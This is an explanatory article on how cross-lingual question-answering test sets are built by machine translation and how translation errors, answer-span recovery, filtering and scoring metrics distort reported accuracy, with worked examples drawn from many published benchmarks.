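# Machine-translated test sets for cross-lingual question answering, and the risks of translating their passages with commercial services

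## Cross-lingual question answering and why its test sets are machine-translated

Cross-lingual question answering means answering a question in one language from a text in another. For example, a museum's chatbot may have to answer a Korean visitor's question from a catalogue that exists only in German. Researchers measure how well language models do this with test sets, which are fixed collections of questions, texts and correct answers. Texts in a dozen languages with matching questions are hard to find, so test-set builders often take an existing set in one language, usually English, and translate its texts with Google Translate or a large language model. This costs little, but the model being tested then reads the translation instead of the original, including any translation errors.

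### One test item

In an invented example, the model gets a question in English: *What did the harbour at Kivisaari ship to England in the 1890s?* With the question, it gets two sentences of Finnish: *Kivisaaren satama valmistui vuonna 1874. 1890-luvulla satamasta vietiin Englantiin tervaa ja sahatavaraa.* (The harbour at Kivisaari opened in 1874. In the 1890s it shipped tar and sawn timber to England.) The test set also stores an English answer, *tar and sawn timber*, which the model is not given.

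The Finnish text is the **context**, which the model must answer from. Here it is two sentences long, but in other sets it is a whole Wikipedia article or a collection of news stories. The stored answer is the **reference answer**, and the score depends on how well the model's answer agrees with it. The item is cross-lingual because the question and context are in different languages. *PAXQA* (Li and Callison-Burch, 2023), which presents a method for generating such items automatically, distinguishes this from *multilingual* question answering, where the set covers many languages but each question is in the same language as its context. It also counts directions, so English and Finnish give four pairings of context and question, two of which are cross-lingual.

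If the Finnish sentences were translated from an English original, the model can be asked the same question twice, once with each version. The **language gap** is its accuracy with the original-language context minus its accuracy with the translated context. A model that answers 82 of 100 items correctly with the originals and 75 with the translations has a gap of 7 points. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure under the same name for AI search agents that receive all the evidence they need, first in English and then in translation. A gap may mean that the model reads Finnish badly or that the translation is bad.

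### How models answer and how researchers score them

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list of answers, such as herring, granite, butter, or tar and sawn timber. These tests are easy to score, but the options help the model. One that only half understands the Finnish can still rule out herring, and one that understands none of it gets about a quarter of the items right by guessing.

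In span extraction, the model has to copy its answer from the context. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) instructs its models to output only the number of the correct answer for a multiple-choice set, but to extract the answer from the passage "without modification" for a span set. Because the copied words are in the language of the context, Li and Callison-Burch point out that context and answer must share a language. The Kivisaari item cannot be a span item because its reference answer is in English, while the correct span would be *tervaa ja sahatavaraa*.

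In open generation, the model writes its answer freely, in whatever language the task requires. This is how people use chatbots, and it is the hardest format to score. For *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation*, Muller, Soldaini and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to write full-sentence answers to questions that previously had only spans. The answer to a Russian question about when the English Revolution ended changed from "1645" to a long sentence that mentions Cromwell, his army and a battle.

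The oldest score is **exact match**, which checks whether two answers are identical after punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the* are removed. It is harsh on small differences in wording. *Quasar* (2017), an English dataset, reports that its human testers lost marks for answering "0" where the reference said "zero". In *SQuAD* (2016), the English reading test that much of this field builds on, people scored only 77.0% by exact match against other people's answers, mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

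**Token F1** gives partial credit. It splits both answers into words ("tokens") and ignores their order. If the model's answer has *p* tokens, the reference has *r*, and they share *c*, then precision is *c/p*, recall is *c/r*, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*p* + *r*).

For the monsoon pair, F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) = 0.67 once *the* is removed. SQuAD takes the highest F1 across each question's reference answers and averages these over all questions, which raises the human score to 86.8%.

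On the Kivisaari item, the correct answer "Tar and lumber" scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57, while the wrong answer "Tar and sawn stone" scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The problem is worse outside English. Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) note in *TyDi QA* that a typical Finnish noun has about 140 forms. If the reference were the Finnish span and a model answered with the dictionary forms, *terva ja sahatavara*, the only shared token would be *ja* ("and"), for an F1 of 0.33. Japanese does not put spaces between words, so the score depends on which program splits the text.

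Muller and colleagues tried BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older word-overlap scores for generated text, but found that neither tracked human opinion, so they had three people vote on each answer instead. Today the judge is usually a language model. This **LLM judge** reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is right. It should accept a correct answer in different words, such as "lumber", but it can also fail in some languages. Lu and colleagues started from an English benchmark judged by Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, which they considered unsuitable for a multilingual test and replaced with GPT-5.4. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026) still uses token F1, so ten-point drops in two papers may not be comparable.

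### Native text, human translation, machine translation

The most natural contexts are texts that people wrote in the language concerned. Clark and colleagues built TyDi QA from such texts, without translation, and it has 204,000 question-answer pairs in 11 languages, including Finnish. Annotators read the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question they really wanted answered that those characters did not answer. They were then given an article found by a Google search of that language's Wikipedia, and marked the paragraph and the shortest span that answered the question, if there was one. But each question comes with an article in its own language, so TyDi QA is multilingual and not cross-lingual.

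*XOR QA* (2021) made part of TyDi QA cross-lingual, using questions in seven languages that had no answer in the Wikipedia of the same language. Professional translators put these questions into English, crowd workers looked for the answers in English Wikipedia, and translators then put the answers for the evaluation items back into the original languages. For one Korean question, about who was prime minister of France in 1993, the answer was in an English passage about one of that prime minister's ministers. The model has to answer the original Korean question using native English text, the reverse of the Kivisaari item. Adding English Wikipedia raised the share of questions with a short answer from 50% to 72%.

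XQuAD is a human-translated test set with the same text in every language. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) introduced it in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, hiring professionals to translate 240 paragraphs and 1,190 question-answer pairs from SQuAD into ten languages. Although it is small and old, researchers still use it, recently in *MLAIRE* (2026). *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains why. Of the sets it tests, only XQuAD has exactly the same passage in different languages, which lets researchers separate the effect of a passage's language from the effect of its content.

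Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues (2019), in *MLQA*, wanted parallel texts too, but thought that translating documents by hand would be a huge amount of work and might produce unnatural text. Instead, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that already said the same thing in several languages. They found 5.4 million such pairs for English and German, but only 1,340 sentences that matched across all seven of their languages, so they settled for sentences that matched across four. Crowd workers wrote questions in English about the English paragraphs, and professional translators translated the questions and marked the answers in the native paragraphs of the other languages. This allows a Hindi question to be paired with an Arabic context. The weakness is that the paragraphs around the matched sentences can differ. Translators found no answer in the target text for 6.6% of the Vietnamese items and 21.9%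 of the German ones.

*MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020) contains questions and answers but no passages. Its 10,000 questions were typed into a search engine in English, and bilingual translators put them into 25 more languages and dialects. The answers are mostly names, dates and numbers taken from the Wikidata database, and translators supplied any that were missing. Each answer is listed with its aliases, so "Persia" counts as well as "Iran". Using MKQA as a cross-lingual reading test requires finding passages elsewhere. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025) kept only the 2,827 questions that also appear in another collection that marks the relevant documents.

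Clark and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues disagree about whether test sets should be translated. Clark and colleagues object that even human translation leaves traces, such as English word order in Czech, where the order is flexible, or more formal word choices. Such text, called **translationese**, makes other languages look more like English and so may inflate the scores of models trained mainly on English. Translated questions also reflect the interests of English speakers. One Bengali question in TyDi QA asks what a sapodilla tastes like, a fruit that an English dataset is unlikely to mention. Longpre and colleagues reply that questions written separately in each language cannot be compared across languages. In TyDi QA, the share of questions with an answer ranges from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic, so a lower Korean score may only mean that the Korean questions are harder.

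Clark and colleagues have the better case when the purpose is to find out how well a model serves people in Bangladesh. But testing whether the language of a context matters requires keeping its content the same across languages, so a person or a machine has to translate it.

### Which way the translation runs

Most machine-translated test sets start in English because the large, carefully checked datasets are in English and the untranslated original provides a baseline for every model. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* leaves questions and answers in English and uses GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence documents into 11 other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Wolof and Zulu. XHotpotQA covers 24 languages and assigns each paragraph a language at random, so a Portuguese question may need one Swedish paragraph and one Dutch one. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025)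 uses Google's service to translate the passages, questions and answers of an older English reasoning test into six languages.

The other direction starts from native text. Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025), in *XRAG*, collected news articles from 2024 in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic and left them as written. They had a language model write questions that take two articles to answer, and hired people to check and translate the questions and answers. For comparison, they also used Google Translate to turn the non-English articles into English, which gives each language an English-only version of the same task. Translating into English can also help someone who runs a question answering system decide whether to translate foreign documents before the model reads them. In this direction the language gap can be negative, because a model that reads English much better than Finnish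 may do better on a decent translation than on the original.

A passage can also be translated from Finnish into, say, Swahili. This makes sense when the aim is to keep English, the strongest language of most models, out of the comparison. But fewer people can read both languages, so errors are harder to catch.

### Translation services and what they cost

A **translation service** is a commercial system that takes text over the internet and returns it in another language. Google Cloud Translation and DeepL are dedicated translators, while GPT-5.4 is a general language model that translates on request. This distinction has blurred, since Google now sells both a conventional neural translator and a translation language model, and DeepL says its translator now runs on its own large language model. With all these services, the customer never holds the model, and the vendor can replace the model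 behind the service (the **service version**). *XOR QA* warned in 2021 that Google's system changes constantly.

The first reason to machine-translate a test set is price. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* page listed $20 per million characters in August 2026, with the first 500,000 each month free and each target language charged separately. Translating 1,000 passages of 1,000 characters each into ten languages would cost $190. For human work, *TransLaw* (2025), a study of translating Hong Kong court judgments, uses a professional rate of $0.12 a word. At about six characters to the word, the same job would cost around $200,000. *TransLaw* reports a similar gap for one judgment of 11,585 words, which costs $1,390 for a person to translate and $0.39 for GPT-4o. The $0.39 excludes proofreading, which the study prices at about $0.04 a word, or some $463 for that judgment.

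Machine translation therefore saves the most money when no one checks the output. Checking is expensive at scale. *MuBench* (2025), a suite of tests in 61 languages, spent about $57,000 on translation with GPT-4o and another $31,000 on human experts to evaluate the translations. Smaller projects often cannot afford this. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) states that its budget did not allow for human translators, and it used Google Translate.

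Machine translation also covers many languages. Google Cloud's *Translation AI* page advertises 189 languages, and DeepL's *Available languages* page advertises more than 1,000 combinations of source and target languages. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (2025), which tracks models across the 100 most spoken languages, uses human-translated tests where they exist and Google's service for the rest. It acknowledges that machine translation is worse for this purpose but calls it a viable alternative where a language has no test. A team can add Wolof to its test set in an afternoon without knowing anyone who speaks it, but then nobody on the team can check whether the translation left out a detail.

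## Building a translated-context test set, and the errors each step introduces

A **translated-context test set** is a test set with machine-translated contexts. To make one, a builder selects items from an existing dataset, splits the contexts into pieces that a translation service will accept, has them translated, decides what to do with the questions and reference answers, discards bad translations and publishes the rest. Any of these steps can introduce errors. **Translation noise** is every difference in meaning or form that translation introduces. Much of it is harmless, such as a formal word where a native writer would have used a plain one. A **translation error** is noise that changes, removes or garbles the meaning.

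### Choosing the source items

A test set translated from English keeps the subject matter of its English source. Kahana, Mathew and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation Methodology for Large Language Models for Multilingual Document Question and Answer*, describe the items in XQuAD as about North American culture and industry, and the Hindi and Thai versions cover the same topics.

The English original may also be in the training data of the model under test, and the model can still recognize the text after translation. For *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft Translator to translate about 3,150 short passages from 20 English books into Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy. They could find no published translations of the books in these languages. GPT-4o still named the right book and author for 69% of the translated passages. Average accuracy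 across all the models tested fell from 36.5% to 6.7% when the researchers masked characters' names in the translated passages. If a test set consists of famous English texts, a model may answer some questions from memory without understanding the translation.

Native texts in other languages are less exposed to this, but translating them into English can lose local names and idioms. *Kivisaari* means "stone island" in Finnish, so a service might translate the name and produce "The harbour at Stone Island opened in 1874", which would no longer match a question about Kivisaari. The Finnish idiom *heittää veivinsä* means "to die", but its literal translation is "to throw one's crank". Kahana and colleagues nevertheless found that GPT-4 answered 64% of questions about Hebrew Wikipedia articles and Israeli technology news correctly after translation into English, compared with 56% in Hebrew.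 This suggests that the model's weaker Hebrew reduced accuracy more than the translation did. The evidence is thin, though. The paper's tests on SQuAD and XQuAD used 50 questions each, and on 50 questions a difference of eight points is four answers.

Source items can also contain errors before translation. MGSM is a set of 250 English school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) reworded 22 of the English problems (8.8%). One describes Kim's profits but ends by asking what Lucas will earn. Another asks how long it takes to peel and cut 60 potatoes, without specifying minutes or seconds. In a third, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, but the stored answer is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien, which is a different amount. A faithful translation copies these errors into every language,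 so comparing the translation with its source will not reveal them.

### Cutting contexts into requests

A language model that translates a long document may stop before the end. Kahana and colleagues had GPT models translate nine corporate sustainability reports, and some of the translations lost most of the document. This loss was not apparent from the scores. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly with the Dutch versions and 63% with the English ones, probably because the English text had been converted from PDF files and was full of stray characters, which translation removed. Comparing the length of each translation with its source would have been a better way to detect missing text.

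Short requests avoid this problem, but then the service translates each piece without the surrounding text. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* introduces MLRBench, which the researchers built from bAbI, an English test whose contexts are chains of simple statements such as "John travelled to the garden". They replaced the characters' names with local ones (Mary became Lihua in the Chinese version) and sent about 8,500 statements to Google Translate one at a time. They argued that such short, formulaic sentences left little room for error.

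The sample item they print has several errors. "Daniel picked up the football there" became *Santiago aprendió a jugar al fútbol allí*, "Santiago learned to play football there". Later, "Daniel left the football" became *Santiago dejó el fútbol*, which a Spanish reader would normally take to mean he gave up the sport. The question is where the football was before the garden. A Spanish reader can still work this out, because Juan later grabs a ball (now *el balón*) in the hallway and takes it to the garden. But a question about where Santiago got the ball would have no answer.

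In the Chinese version, Lihua's name is 梨花 in three sentences and 丽华 in the next two. Both are written *Lihua* in Latin letters, and a service that gets one sentence at a time can't keep the name consistent. As a result, the context seems to be about two people. The questions also went to Google separately, so a question about Lihua could use either name.

Another way is to join the pieces of an item into one request and split the result afterwards. EU20, a suite of five English tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages, was built this way, with separator tags between the question and each answer option and DeepL set to ignore the tags. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) checked the translations in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*. The most obvious damage was in HellaSwag, where a model reads the start of a short scene and picks the best continuation. Of its 10,042 items,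 327 had empty answer options in at least one language, and 257 of those had them in two or more. Thellmann and colleagues suspect the cause was options that were only sentence fragments.

### Calling the service

Some parts of a text must come through translation unchanged. For one of their tests, Srivastava and colleagues replaced a character's name with a mask for the model to fill in. A translator might have treated the mask as an ordinary word, so they swapped it for a code string before translation and counted the code strings in the result.

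A builder who translates with a language model can also generate several versions of each text. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) tried this in *Recovered in Translation*, using GPT-4o mini to translate from English into Ukrainian. They scored the results with COMET, a neural model that rates translations. On one standard set, a single translation scored 0.827, and having the model check its own work lowered the score to 0.821. The score was 0.843 when the model merged five versions into one, and 0.845 when it ranked five versions and corrected the winner, which took 11 calls per text.

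Merging can also introduce errors. In one example from Yukhymenko and colleagues, two of the three versions shown correctly use "lifespan", while the third uses "life cycle", which means something different in biology. The merged version uses "life cycle".

Thellmann and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on the kinds of errors that a service makes. They evaluated all five EU20 tests with two methods. The first was **quality estimation**, in which a program scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. Their program, xCOMET-XXL, gives scores from 0 to 1. In the second, three language models marked the errors in each item and rated them major if they impaired the meaning and minor otherwise. An error counted if at least two models marked one of that type. The table gives the results, with the cleanest test first.

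| Test | Median quality estimate (range over 20 languages) | Items with no error found | Share of accuracy errors rated major |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% | 81.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% | 75.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% | 83.4% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% | 87.6% |

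Accuracy errors, which include mistranslations, were the most common type, and most were major. More than 90% of fluency errors were minor. Error rates varied more by test than by language. In HellaSwag, 744 of every 1,000 Latvian items had an accuracy error, while in ARC the figure was between about 90 and 250, depending on the language.

The most worrying result for question answering is that longer translations generally got lower scores. The effect was strongest in HellaSwag, whose items typically run to well over 100 words, and many question-answering contexts are at least that long. The scoring may explain some of this, since Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that quality estimation programs are unreliable on longer texts. But the three language models also rated HellaSwag worst, so the scoring program is unlikely to be the whole explanation. No one has checked these error labels by hand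 on a large scale.

Thellmann and colleagues also compared three existing translations of MMLU on 2,378 shared items in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. DeepL produced the EU20 version, ChatGPT produced another, and Google Translate produced Global-MMLU, part of which people then edited. DeepL had the highest median quality estimate in all five languages, from 0.91 to 0.96, but the others were 0.01 to 0.05 behind. On HellaSwag, ChatGPT was slightly ahead of DeepL in Spanish, French and Romanian.

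The ChatGPT translations date from 2023, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models. Raw DeepL output also scored higher than text that people had partly corrected, which is odd. Either DeepL was better, or differences of a few hundredths do not mean much to a human reader.

### Errors in a human-translated set

Hiring professional translators does not remove the problem, as MGSM shows. Peter and colleagues found that a German problem about how many girls are *not* in the girl scouts had lost its "not". A seller who rounds his prices to the nearest dollar in English rounds them up in German. An orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon became one that costs "5 times less", and Tuesday became Thursday. In another problem, every second glass is cheaper in English, but every additional glass is cheaper in German.

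To find such errors, they took translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate them, and checked whether the models could now solve them. This missed the Thursday error because most models guessed what the problem meant and answered correctly. Someone noticed it by reading the question.

They also found that the scoring script treated a dot as a decimal point, although *2.000* can mean two thousand in French. The script also could not match answers in Bengali digits. Fixing only how the script parsed answers raised Gemma 3 27B's score on the Bengali problems from 45.2% to 86.4%.

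The two repairs together removed most of the language gap. GPT-5's score rose from 97.6% to 99.6% in English and from 80.0% to 98.4% in French. Of the 18.4 points gained in French, 10 came from reading the answers properly and 8.4 from correcting the questions.

Some of this improvement follows from the correction method, because Peter and colleagues kept retranslating or rewording the questions they had flagged until models could solve them. They may also have removed questions that were correct but hard. Still, errors like the missing "not" are obvious, and Gemma 3 12B still scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili on the corrected set.

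### Translating the questions and reference answers

The simplest choice for cross-lingual question answering is to leave the question and reference answer in English, as Lu and colleagues do. Then only the context can contain translation errors. Many builders translate the question and answer too, because they also want to test each language on its own.

If the service translates the parts of an item separately, the translations may not match. In the Chinese sample item from *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, "hallway" is 走廊 (corridor) everywhere in the context, but the reference answer is 门厅 (entrance hall). MLRBench counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer in any of the set's languages. A model that correctly copies 走廊 from the context therefore gets no credit.

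Yukhymenko and colleagues collected similar errors from existing Ukrainian translations of MMLU. The answer option "Only I", where *I* is a Roman numeral, became *Тільки я*, "only me". An "aquatic organism" became a "watery" one, and a "long lifespan" became a long "life cycle". They blame translating questions and options separately. This is a good explanation for the numeral, since nothing in "Only I" alone shows that *I* is one. It is less convincing for "watery", which a service could write even when given the whole question.

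Separate translation can also reveal the answer. Yukhymenko and colleagues give an example from Winogrande, an English test in which the model fills a gap with one of two nouns. In the example, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two is not ruined. English "was" fits either noun. In MuBench's Ukrainian version the verb is neuter (*було*), so the answer has to be *ліжко* (bed), because *ковдра* (blanket) is feminine. A model can therefore pick the right option from grammar alone, without any reasoning about wine. Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed this by printing the verb with all its possible endings.

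Translating the context can make a test question easier, even if the question stays in English. For example, an English context might read "The clerk took the letter out of the drawer because it was damp", and the question might be what was damp. In French, a letter is feminine and a drawer masculine, so the service has to choose between *elle* and *il*. The pronoun gives the model the answer if the service chooses correctly, and makes the passage support the wrong answer if it doesn't.

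Translating everything in one request helps with most of these problems, but not the last one. A service given the question with the context may even make the choice more consistently, and so leak the answer more often.

### Finding a span answer again

In span extraction the reference answer is a stretch of the context, so the builder has to find it again after translation. In *XLDA*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) translated SQuAD's contexts, questions and answers separately to make training data, then searched each translated context for the translated answer. They found it for 70% of the Spanish items, 69% of the French, 65% of the German and only 45% of the Russian.

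Russian probably did worst because its nouns change their endings, and Finnish would have the same problem. Translated alone, "tar and sawn timber" is *terva ja sahatavara*, but the Kivisaari context has *tervaa ja sahatavaraa*, so an exact search fails although both translations are right. A search can also find the wrong match. Singh and colleagues took the first match, so if the answer is a year that occurs twice in the context, they may have marked the wrong one.

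For the items that failed, they put a special symbol on each side of the answer in the English context, translated the context, and looked for the symbols in the translation. They report recovering 81% of the German answer spans this way, and 96% or 97% of the French, Spanish and Russian ones. But the symbols changed the gender and tense of some translations. When Singh and colleagues added these items to their training data, results got worse in all the languages, and they went back to only the items from the first search.

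The loss matters more in a test set than in training data. If 55% of the Russian items drop out, the remaining ones are mostly those whose answers do not change form, such as numbers, and these are likely to be easier. Open generation avoids this step because the model writes *tar and sawn timber* in English, the reference answer is also in English, and nobody has to locate the answer in the Finnish text. Scoring becomes harder, however, because a program or an LLM judge has to decide whether "tar and lumber" is close enough.

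### Filtering

Most builders then run an automatic check and remove what fails it. Albalak, Levy and Wang (2022), in *Addressing Issues of Cross-Linguality in Open-Retrieval Question Answering Systems For Emergent Domains*, built En2All, a set of English questions about COVID-19 with answers in eight other languages. They translated the answers with MarianMT, which is free software rather than a commercial service. They then compared the translations with the English answers using LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in 109 languages into vectors that are close together when the meanings are similar. They removed every translation whose similarity fell below a threshold.

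The filter removed about 38% of the items, and the share varied widely by language. Spanish kept 6,620 of 8,695 items and Russian 4,137 of 8,156, but Vietnamese kept only 531 of 8,072. The Vietnamese translations may have been very poor, or LaBSE may give Vietnamese lower scores than other languages. A search model trained on the filtered data put a matching document in its top five for 32.9% of queries, compared with 30.1% for a model trained on the unfiltered data.

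This would be a problem in a test set, because Spanish and Vietnamese scores would then come from different questions. Srivastava and colleagues avoided it by deleting a failed passage in every language. They flagged a translation if it had the wrong number of code strings, if a run of 15 tokens appeared three or more times, or if a language detector identified it as English. They retranslated flagged passages with Google Translate, which produced 0.12% of the data, or about 23 of some 19,000 translations. Five passages failed again and were deleted. Under the same rule, Albalak and colleagues would have kept at most 531 items in all eight languages.

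None of the checks in OWL would detect a missing "not", and checks on meaning are not much more reliable. MLRBench compared each context with its translation, then translated the translation back into English and compared again. The second comparison gave a similarity of 0.97 or 0.98 for the contexts in every language. A manual review of a random 5% of the data found no misleading translations.

Yet their own sample item translates a football as the sport and gives one woman two different names. Back-translation hides the second error, since 梨花 and 丽华 can both return to English as "Lihua". The similarity is also averaged over a whole passage, so one wrong sentence in 24 hardly changes it. The average can therefore be high even when the sentence that a question depends on is mistranslated.

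### Release

The last step is to publish the translated texts as fixed files, called a **frozen translation**, so that others don't have to translate them again. This is mostly bookkeeping, but items can go missing. Thellmann and colleagues found that EU20's German version of HellaSwag lacked 63 items, and that its Spanish, French and Italian versions lacked four each.

They also found two errors in the worked examples that a tester can put in the prompt before the real question. For ARC, the translated examples came from both the easy and the hard part of the test, while the English ones came only from the part under test, so scores in English and the other languages were not quite comparable. For HellaSwag, the translated examples came from the test questions themselves, so a prompt could occasionally include the question being tested and its answer. Thellmann and colleagues calculated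 that this happens about once in a thousand questions and adds at most 0.08 percentage points to a score, so they did not rerun the tests.

A repaired version of EU20 has been published. Only the defective fields were overwritten, again using DeepL, and every change was logged. The other translations are unchanged, but the repaired fields may come from a different version of DeepL than the text around them.

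MGSM's errors lasted longer. The set came out in 2022, and Peter and colleagues published their corrected version in 2025. The developers of Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 3 have reported scores on the original. Peter and colleagues caution against comparing scores on the corrected version directly with earlier scores, because they also changed the English questions.

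## How a translation error reaches the score in open generation

Many translation errors never affect a score. If a service gets the harbour's opening year wrong, a model can still answer the question about what Kivisaari shipped to England. An error costs accuracy only when it touches something the question depends on. Call an item **damaged** if its translated context contains such an error, and **sound** if it does not. The accuracy that a test reports is then a weighted average over the two groups:

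observed accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on sound items + *e* × accuracy on damaged items,

where *e* is the share of damaged items. If the test uses token F1, average F1 takes the place of accuracy.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a test set has 500 items with contexts translated from English into Finnish, and translation errors damage 60 of the items (12%). A model correctly answers 80% of the 440 sound items (352) and 15% of the damaged ones (9), so its observed accuracy is 361 out of 500, or 72.2%.

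With the original English contexts, the same model scores 84%, so the language gap is 11.8 points. On the sound Finnish items, the model scores only 4 points lower than in English. The other 7.8 points come from the damaged items and equal *e* times the difference in accuracy between sound and damaged items (0.12 × 65).

Now the builder sends the contexts to a better service, and the share of damaged items falls to 5%. The score becomes 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 15 = 76.75%, a rise of 4.55 points with no change in the model. If one team tests an old model on the first translation and another team tests a new model on the second, the new model gains 4.55 points from the translation alone.

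Splitting the gap into 4 and 7.8 points assumes that the damaged items would have been as easy as the others if the service had translated them well. They may not have been, because long passages tend to get worse translations and questions about long passages may be harder in any language. Some of the 7.8 points may therefore come from harder questions rather than translation errors.

The split also depends on what counts as damage, since a broader definition gives a larger *e* and a smaller loss per item. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, counted every translation in which GPT-5.2 marked at least one error, whether or not the question depended on it. That was 63% of their data, and an error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 6.76 points on average, for a total loss of about 4.3 points. Either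 definition works, but both numbers have to come from the same one. Multiplying their 63% by the 65 points in the invented example would wrongly give a loss of 41 points.

### Comparing two translations item by item

A score on 500 questions is uncertain because another 500 would have given a different score. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. For 72.2% on 500 questions, this is 3.9 points either way. If the builder treats the two translations as independent tests, the margin on their difference is 5.4 points, so the 4.55-point rise could be due to chance.

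But both translations contain the same 500 questions. Much of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be in the set, and this affects both scores alike. What remains comes from the items whose result changed. If *b* items went from wrong to right and *c* went from right to wrong, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its margin is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

In the example, the new translation repairs 35 items. On average, the model's answer changes from wrong to right on about 24 of them and from right to wrong on 1. The margin of error is 1.9 points, so the rise in score is very unlikely to be due to chance. A real retranslation also rewords items that were already translated well, which will change some of the model's answers to them. If another 20 answers change in each direction, the margin of error grows to 3.1 points, which is still smaller than the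 rise.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM translations of the same items with a paired bootstrap, which draws items at random, with repeats, keeps both translations of each item together, and recalculates the difference many times. On 100 Tamil reading items, 25 models averaged 9.0 points more with the LLM translation (95% interval 4.8 to 13.7). For German, the difference was 0.1 points (95% interval −1.0 to 1.2).

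### The context no longer contains the answer

Most obviously, a translation error lowers accuracy when it drops the answer or replaces it with something else. The two cases look different in the results. If the answer is missing, a careful model may reply that the passage does not give the answer. If the service translated "tar" as *turvetta* (peat), a model that reads Finnish perfectly will answer "peat and sawn timber", and nothing in its reply shows that the translation is wrong.

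Thellmann and colleagues' study of translation errors includes cases where the translation changed a question's meaning. A Danish science question asked about a shorter stopping time instead of a shorter stopping distance. A Slovenian maths problem changed feet to metres, which invalidates the calculation. In each case, a model solved the English version and failed the translation. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a paper on classifying models' reasoning failures, compares the numbers in nine translations of each problem. One item with altered numbers directly caused the only two scores of 0.0% in its results, for Bengali and Chinese in one round of the test.

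An item damaged by translation lowers the score more in open generation than in a multiple-choice test, where a model can still guess. In open generation, the model gets almost none of these items right unless it knows the answer. Two of the three tests behind the 6.76-point estimate are multiple choice, so the loss per error in open generation may be larger than that estimate suggests.

In *ASKQE*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested which translation errors change answers. They took English texts about COVID-19 translated into five languages and had GPT-4o insert eight kinds of errors. Google Translate then translated the altered texts back into English, and Llama 3 70B answered the same questions from the original sentence and from the back-translated one. When the inserted error was a misspelling, the two answers had an average F1 of 0.815 and matched exactly 68% of the time. When the error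 changed the meaning of a word or phrase, F1 fell to 0.496 and exact matches to 38%.

More than a third of the answers stayed exactly the same even when the meaning had changed, probably because the questions covered the whole sentence and many did not touch the altered phrase. The misspelling result is more surprising, since a misspelled word or two should rarely stop anyone from answering. Some of the mismatches probably come from Google Translate, which rewords text. The experiment is better evidence of how kinds of error compare than of how much each one lowers accuracy.

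### The answer is right but in other words

Exact match and token F1 mark down right answers in different words, and this lowers accuracy even when the translation is perfect.

Names that pass through another alphabet are the clearest case. Suppose an English passage mentions the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, and a service correctly translates it into Russian. The model receives the name only in Cyrillic and has to convert it back to Latin letters. It may write "Sofia Kovalevskaia", a legitimate spelling, but neither word matches the reference answer, so exact match and token F1 are both zero. With the English passage, the model would have copied the original spelling and received full scores. The language gap then includes this difference, as if the model had handled the Russian poorly.

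*Retrieval-augmented generation in multilingual settings* (Chirkova, Rau and colleagues, 2024) proposed **character 3-gram recall** for this problem. It cuts each word of the reference answer into overlapping groups of three letters (*sof, ofy, fya, kov, ova* and so on) and measures the share that appear in the model's answer. For the two spellings of Kovalevskaya, 9 of 13 groups match, so the answer scores 69.2% instead of 0. The measure is still in use, for example in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

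Character 3-gram recall has its own faults. If the reference answer is 1874 and the model answers 1875, one of the two 3-grams (187) matches, so a wrong year gets half marks. *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* recommends the metric partly because it penalizes hallucinations, but it does so only when the invented text replaces the right answer. Recall ignores extra text, so the answer "tar, sawn timber, granite and herring" loses nothing for the invented granite and herring.

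Lists of aliases, like MKQA's, can avoid the spelling problem, but they may be missing from translated test sets. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses a six-language version of TriviaQA, an English trivia set. This version has main answers in all six languages but aliases only in English.

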